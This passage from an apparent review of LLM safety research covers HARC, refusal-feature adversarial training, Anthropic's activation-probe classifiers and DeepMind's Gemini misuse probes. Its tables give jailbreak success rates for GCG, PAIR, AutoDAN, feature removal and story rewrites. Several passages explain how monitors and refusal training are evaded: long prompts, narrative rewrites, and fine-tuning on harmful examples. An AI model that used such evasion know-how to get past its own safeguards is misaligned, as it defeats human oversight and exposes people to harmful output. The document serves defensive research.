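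Chua and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test adaptive attacks. An attacker who knows about HARC could search for prompts that keep both signals low, as CodeAttack seems to do by accident.

HARC also offers little protection once someone can change the model's weights. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples returned the HARC version of Llama 3.1 8B to roughly its original behaviour, about as quickly as it undid plain refusal training. The circuit-breaker version kept some of its resistance until about 400 examples. The researchers attribute HARC's fragility to the fact that it changes only a small part of the activations, which is also why it preserves general ability.

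### Training a model to refuse without its usual signal

Unlike HARC, which strengthens the signals a model already uses, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) hides the most prominent one during training so that the model learns to manage without it. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, developed it after studying how four kinds of attack change the activations of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B.

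Researchers defined a refusal feature as the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, measured at the last token of the user's turn. Successful attacks shifted activations in roughly the opposite direction, much more consistently than chance would predict. When the researchers restored the feature to its normal value for harmful requests, most of the attacks stopped working. They concluded that different attacks work by the same mechanism, removing this feature.

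Adversarial training normally exposes a model to attacks while it learns, and finding those attacks takes a lot of computation. ReFAT imitates them by subtracting the feature. For a harmful request, the loss is

L = −p · log P(refusal | H − R) − (1 − p) · log P(refusal | H)

where H stands for the model's activations, R for the refusal feature at each layer, and p for the chance of removing the feature on a given pass. When the feature is missing, the model can reduce its loss only by finding other evidence of harm in the prompt. The researchers recompute R every few steps, so if the model comes to rely on a new dominant direction, training removes that one too. The model also practises answering harmless requests with its activations intact. Nothing is missing when people use the finished model.

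The table shows attack success rates in per cent, averaged over three automated judges. Each cell gives the rate for the original model, then for the model after refusal training on the same data, then for the ReFAT model.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 / 4.9 / 7.6 | 41.1 / 13.5 / 5.8 | 28.7 / 5.1 / 5.2 |
| GCG | 27.1 / 28.3 / 13.3 | 63.5 / 57.5 / 16.6 | 61.4 / 54.7 / 11.6 |
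| PAIR | 29.9 / 29.1 / 11.5 | 69.7 / 43.4 / 21.8 | 38.4 / 29.5 / 8.8 |
| AutoDAN | 2.1 / 1.5 / 0.9 | 77.4 / 50.1 / 28.5 | 13.0 / 11.8 / 6.5 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 7.1 / 7.2 / 5.5 | 72.9 / 15.3 / 6.5 | 26.2 / 9.9 / 9.9 |
| Removing the feature directly | 53.3 / 50.8 / 10.4 | 85.6 / 70.0 / 21.1 | 92.8 / 44.2 / 18.8 |

The two trained versions differ only in whether training removed the feature. Ordinary refusal training did little against GCG, but ReFAT cut the attack's success rate by more than half on all three models. On plain requests, however, the ReFAT version of Llama gave slightly more harmful answers than the version with ordinary refusal training.

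Other forms of adversarial training sometimes did as well as ReFAT. Latent adversarial training, which searches for damaging changes to the activations, reduced GCG's success rate on Llama to 9.1%, though PAIR still succeeded 20.7% of the time. ReFAT's main advantage over these methods is that it uses less compute. It needs about 1.5 forward passes per training step, compared with 11 for latent adversarial training and more than 2,500 for a method that runs GCG during training.

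The ReFAT models answered about as many harmless XSTest questions as the models with ordinary refusal training. These scores may be slightly inflated, because both sets of models had trained on 150 other XSTest questions.

Some GCG prompts still defeated the ReFAT version of Llama by pushing it to answer in Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues suggest that the harmless instructions they used to compute the feature were too uniform in language and style. If so, the feature they removed may not be the one that matters when the model writes in another language.

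Later results have weakened the premise that attacks all remove the same feature. Chua and colleagues measured three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and found that they did not all lower the same signal. Yu and colleagues may have measured a mixture of the harmfulness and refusal signals, since they describe their refusal feature as a predictor of harmfulness and read it at the end of the user's turn. If so, attacks that suppress different signals would all appear to suppress the same feature. Yu and colleagues also averaged the shift over many prompts, which hides any prompts that shifted in a different direction.

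The restoration experiment is also inconclusive, because adding a refusal direction can cause a refusal even if the attack works through another mechanism.

ReFAT can be useful even if the premise is only partly true. A model trained to refuse without its main signal should better resist any attack that weakens that signal, even if the attack has other effects too. It is hard to say whether ReFAT or HARC works better, because the HARC experiments did not include ReFAT and the two studies used different models and judges.

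### A probe that screens every exchange

Using a monitor doesn't require changing the model's own behaviour. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations from all of Claude's layers while the model processes a request and writes its answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, with nearly equal weights, to decide whether to block the exchange.

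Training such a probe is awkward, because each label applies to a whole exchange and the probe has to score it token by token. A harmful exchange may start with an innocent paragraph, and standard training would penalise the probe for giving that paragraph a low score. Cunningham and colleagues solve this by weighting the error at each token:

w_t = exp(z_t) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens

Here z_t is the probe's score at token t, averaged over the most recent 16 tokens so that one odd word cannot trigger a block. If an exchange had only two scores, −3 for the innocent opening and 2 for the harmful part, the weights would be 0.7% and 99.3%, so training would almost ignore the opening. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts most of the weight on false alarms.

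On about 7,000 saved exchanges from people trying to jailbreak Claude, the attack success rate against the probe alone was about 1.4%, nearly as low as against the Haiku 4.5 classifier, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and the classifier disagreed more than two text classifiers did, and combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone. This suggests Claude's activations provide evidence that the text classifier misses.

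The researchers then ran the full system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic during December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which scores real exchanges without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 109 of every 110 exchanges it received.

The system flagged 0.05% of traffic, but the paper does not report how many of the flagged queries were harmful, so this figure is only an upper limit on the share that the system would wrongly block. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with 0.38% for Anthropic's first published system, but most of that improvement came before the probe was added. Their own version of the older design flagged 0.073%, and a two-stage system with no probe flagged 0.036%.

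The probe clearly reduces computation, to about an eighth of what the two-stage version without a probe needs. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the whole system adds roughly 1% to the computation of running Claude.

People paid to break the system spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Attackers had found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older design, so the new rate is about a quarter of the old one, but a single discovery is weak evidence. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time if attempts were independent. The results also depend on who is attacking, as expert attackers outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks,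 which work on all or most target questions, for the two-stage system without a probe.

### What happens when the prompts change

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, covers failures in much more detail. The probes were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks by reading only the user's input. False alarms are hard to avoid in this area because most harmless security questions closely resemble harmful ones.

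A common type of probe scores every token and averages the scores, so in a long prompt the harmless text outweighs the harmful part. For example, if a 100-token request scores 4 per token and sits among 9,900 tokens of ordinary code that score −1, the average is −0.95. Taking the highest score instead would catch the request, but a long harmless prompt also has more chances to contain one suspicious token. One probe that relied on maximum scores flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. For further tests, the researchers selected a probe that averages the scores within short windows and takes the highest average.

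The table compares an averaging linear probe, the selected probe, and Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to classify the prompt. The team trained both probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but not on long prompts or jailbreaks.

| Prompts | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests inside long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
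| Multi-turn conversations | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Narrative rewrites | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary short coding prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long coding prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Multi-turn security discussions | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |

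The averaging probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt, even though the same model's activations contained enough information for the selected probe to catch 97% of them.

The selected probe missed only 2.4% of known jailbreaks, a lower rate than for plain requests. However, it may partly be reacting to the jailbreak wrappers, as some of the readouts described earlier did. The tests can't rule this out because none of the harmless test sets consists of harmless requests in the same wrappers.

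The most worrying result is that the selected probe missed 42.5% of attacks rewritten as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the rewriting, and an automated judge checked that each rewritten prompt still led to a harmful answer. Kramár and colleagues call this test adaptive red teaming, although the final version rewrites each request only once. A more elaborate search with repeated feedback worked no better. The researchers state that their techniques do not greatly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and that even known jailbreaks get past every classifier they tested at least some of the time.

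Even with a low false-alarm rate, false alarms can outnumber real attacks. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack and the selected probe performs as it did on short prompts. Among a million prompts, it would catch about 91 of 100 attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless prompts. A second model can sort through the flagged prompts at low cost. When the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify the 8% of prompts the probe was least certain about, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report that a combination of the two can make fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. The error bars were wide, so the cost saving is more certain than the accuracy gain.

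*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly review of research papers, notes how similar the Anthropic and DeepMind designs are. The DeepMind team built on earlier probe work from Anthropic, so the designs are not fully independent. The tests are harder to compare, because Anthropic's test covers weapons and uses both the prompt and the answer, and DeepMind's paper does not give a flag rate for the probes now running in Gemini.

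### Why a block is not a refusal

A monitor can block an exchange without the model refusing; the model may have been willing to answer or have already started. The monitor doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who runs the model without it can get the harmful answer. A developer can enforce monitoring only if it keeps the weights private. The protection from training methods such as HARC and ReFAT is built into the weights, although the fine-tuning result for HARC shows how easily someone can remove it.

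The difference also changes what an attacker has to do. In the simple model used earlier, raising the competing signal t makes the language model comply but does not affect a monitor that reads only the harm signal h. The language model refuses only when h exceeds t by more than 0.5, so a rewrite that lowers h to 0.4 makes it comply even with t at zero. A monitor with a threshold of 1.0 would also miss the prompt. The two safeguards then fail together, the pattern Karne found when a monitor mostly caught requests that the model already refused.

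A low attack success rate for a monitored product is not evidence that the model inside it refuses robustly, and users may still have seen harmful text. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as stopped if the system flags it at any point while Claude is writing, and they note that this may underestimate the attack success rate. An input monitor like DeepMind's can act before the answer begins, but it has to classify the request without access to the model's response.
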